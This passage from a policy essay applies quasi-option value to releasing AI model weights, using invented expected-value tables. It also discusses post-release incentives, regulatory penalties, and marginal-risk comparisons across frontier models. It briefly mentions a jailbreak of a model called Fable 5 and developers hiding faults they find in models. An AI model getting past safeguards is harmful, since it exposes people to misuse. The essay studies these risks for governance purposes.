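*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed this problem for wild land. A landowner can preserve a wilderness now and develop it later, after learning more about what it is worth, but can't restore it once it is developed. The paper showed that this chance to learn gives preservation extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

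Publishing a model's weights is like developing the land. Suppose publication would bring users $50 million in benefits, $5 million of it in the first month, but there is a 10% chance that the model has an ability criminals could use to cause $300 million of harm. A month of tests would be enough to tell whether it does. Withholding the weights forever would prevent $30 million of expected harm but deprive users of $50 million in benefits, so under the simple rule the developer could publish at once.

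| Choice (invented figures) | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +$50 million | −$250 million | +$20 million |
| Wait a month, then publish if safe | +$45 million | $0 | +$40.5 million |
| Host the model for a month, then publish if safe | +$50 million | −$5 million | +$44.5 million |

Waiting is worth about twice as much as publishing immediately. Hosting the model first is better still, assuming users get the same benefit in that month and criminals could do only $10 million of harm before the developer switched it off. This supports the staged release Barrett proposed. Option value is therefore a much stronger argument for caution about publishing weights than about launching a hosted model. It can also justify a short, reversible shutdown after a hosted launch, such as the first days of the Fable 5 suspension.

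Waiting has this value only if someone learns something. If the month of tests gave no useful information and the developer published anyway, the expected result would be $15 million, which is less than if it had published at once. Time can also help defenders prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said after the Hugging Face breach that companies might have to pace AI development so that society has time to "harden".

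The argument is also weaker when delay itself causes irreversible harm. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. If doctors could use the model to find treatments, or security staff could use it to stop attacks, waiting a month might lead to deaths or leave hospitals open to attack. In the example, waiting is better than publishing immediately only if the month's delay costs less than about $28 million. Amodei, who wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, also worries about delaying the medicines AI may help discover. New drugs already take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process.

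French environmental law includes this limit. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote a 1995 law under which a lack of scientific certainty should not delay measures against serious and irreversible damage, provided they come "at an acceptable cost". A developer that invokes caution therefore still has to estimate the losses from delay, including those to people who would have benefited from the model.

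### What would each rule reward?

Milder treatment after release rewards companies for launching early. In the payment example, $9 million of expected harm is enough to delay a launch but not to switch off a service that customers depend on. A developer that suspects a fault could avoid the delay by launching before its tests are finished. It could then attract more customers who would find it hard to leave, which would make a shutdown even harder to justify, or publish the weights, which would limit the reach of any response. Jackson points out that companies have clear financial reasons to have the best model on the market.

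The decision rule has this weakness even though it doesn't mention release. A regulator can reduce it by separating what should happen to the model from what the company owes for launching it. The regulator might leave the payment model running with a classifier, because that is best for customers, and still make the developer pay for the harm. A developer that expected to pay $9 million would gain nothing by launching early to save $3 million. This approach requires records of what the company knew before launch, and it wouldn't work if the damage exceeded what the company could pay.

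A company that expects harsher treatment after release has more reason to test thoroughly first, but once the model is on sale, it has less reason to look for faults or report them. Suppose reporting a fault would lead to a shutdown that cost the developer $10 million, and hiding it carried a 10% chance of being caught. The fine for hiding the fault would have to exceed $100 million to make reporting cheaper, far more than New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation.

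Legal liability could add to the problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company that recognises a risk, adds safeguards and later weakens them will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A company that never looked for the risk would have no record of recognising it. Strict rules for released models could also lead developers to do more of their risky work with internal models, which outsiders rarely see.

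The best remedy is to depend less on companies' willingness to report. After the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called for independent oversight, arguing that such decisions should not rest only on a company's voluntary process. Regulators could also penalize companies much less for faults they report promptly than for faults they hide. They could still treat the model just as strictly, because a fault is equally dangerous whoever reports it.

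### What can other models already do?

Developers often defend a model by comparing it with what people can already use. This measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. Tse and colleagues agree that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

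In the decision rule, the comparison affects the share of harm that an action would prevent. If criminals can switch to an equally capable model within minutes, withdrawing the first one prevents very little harm, and lawful users lose access to it. Anthropic made a version of this argument about the jailbreak of Fable 5.

According to Williams and colleagues, misuse stays at the same level only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. Comparing the models is a poor guide to accidents, which increase with the number of people using a faulty model. Early payments by a competitor's model don't reduce the losses caused by the payment model, but they matter if customers would move to the competitor after a shutdown.

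By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but a company may not know enough about its rival's model and safeguards to check whether they are met.

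The main danger, as with OpenAI's moving standard for gpt-oss, is that companies use each release to justify the next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it is inappropriate to compare a new model with every available one, because some of those lack sufficient safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

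Even a very large risk can look small when people divide it this way. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that with three to ten developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The post's author replied with an example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%, and removing one developer would lower it only to 96%. Each could truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total.

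A regulator can make the same mistake by applying the decision rule to one model at a time. Suppose five hosted models are equally useful for fraud that costs $100 million a month, and restricting each one would cost $10 million. Restricting only one prevents 5% of the fraud, or $5 million, because most criminals move to the other four. No single restriction is worthwhile. Restricting all five prevents 80%, or $80 million, at a cost of $50 million, so the regulator should restrict them all.

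*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes something similar for models in development. When one developer discovers dangerous capabilities in a model, the others are told and also pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. Pausing together addresses the complaint that a company gains nothing by stopping alone. Coordination works less well if one of the five models is open-weight and widely downloaded, because criminals can keep using it whatever the other four developers do. In that case, the comparison with available models may be correct, and restricting the hosted models would mostly inconvenience lawful users.

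The baseline also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that different developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from those that include the most dangerous models already available. With the second kind, each model can look safe enough even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

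A regulator could use both baselines for different purposes. Today's models are the right comparison for deciding whether withdrawing one product would prevent harm, since criminals can switch to them. The technology of 2023 is better for tracking how much risk AI has added overall, and for deciding when to restrict a whole group of models or pay for better defences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that total risk is harder to measure than the difference between two models. It also doesn't have to rise with every release. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. A regulator would therefore need to update its estimate of total risk as hospitals, banks and software makers repair their systems.
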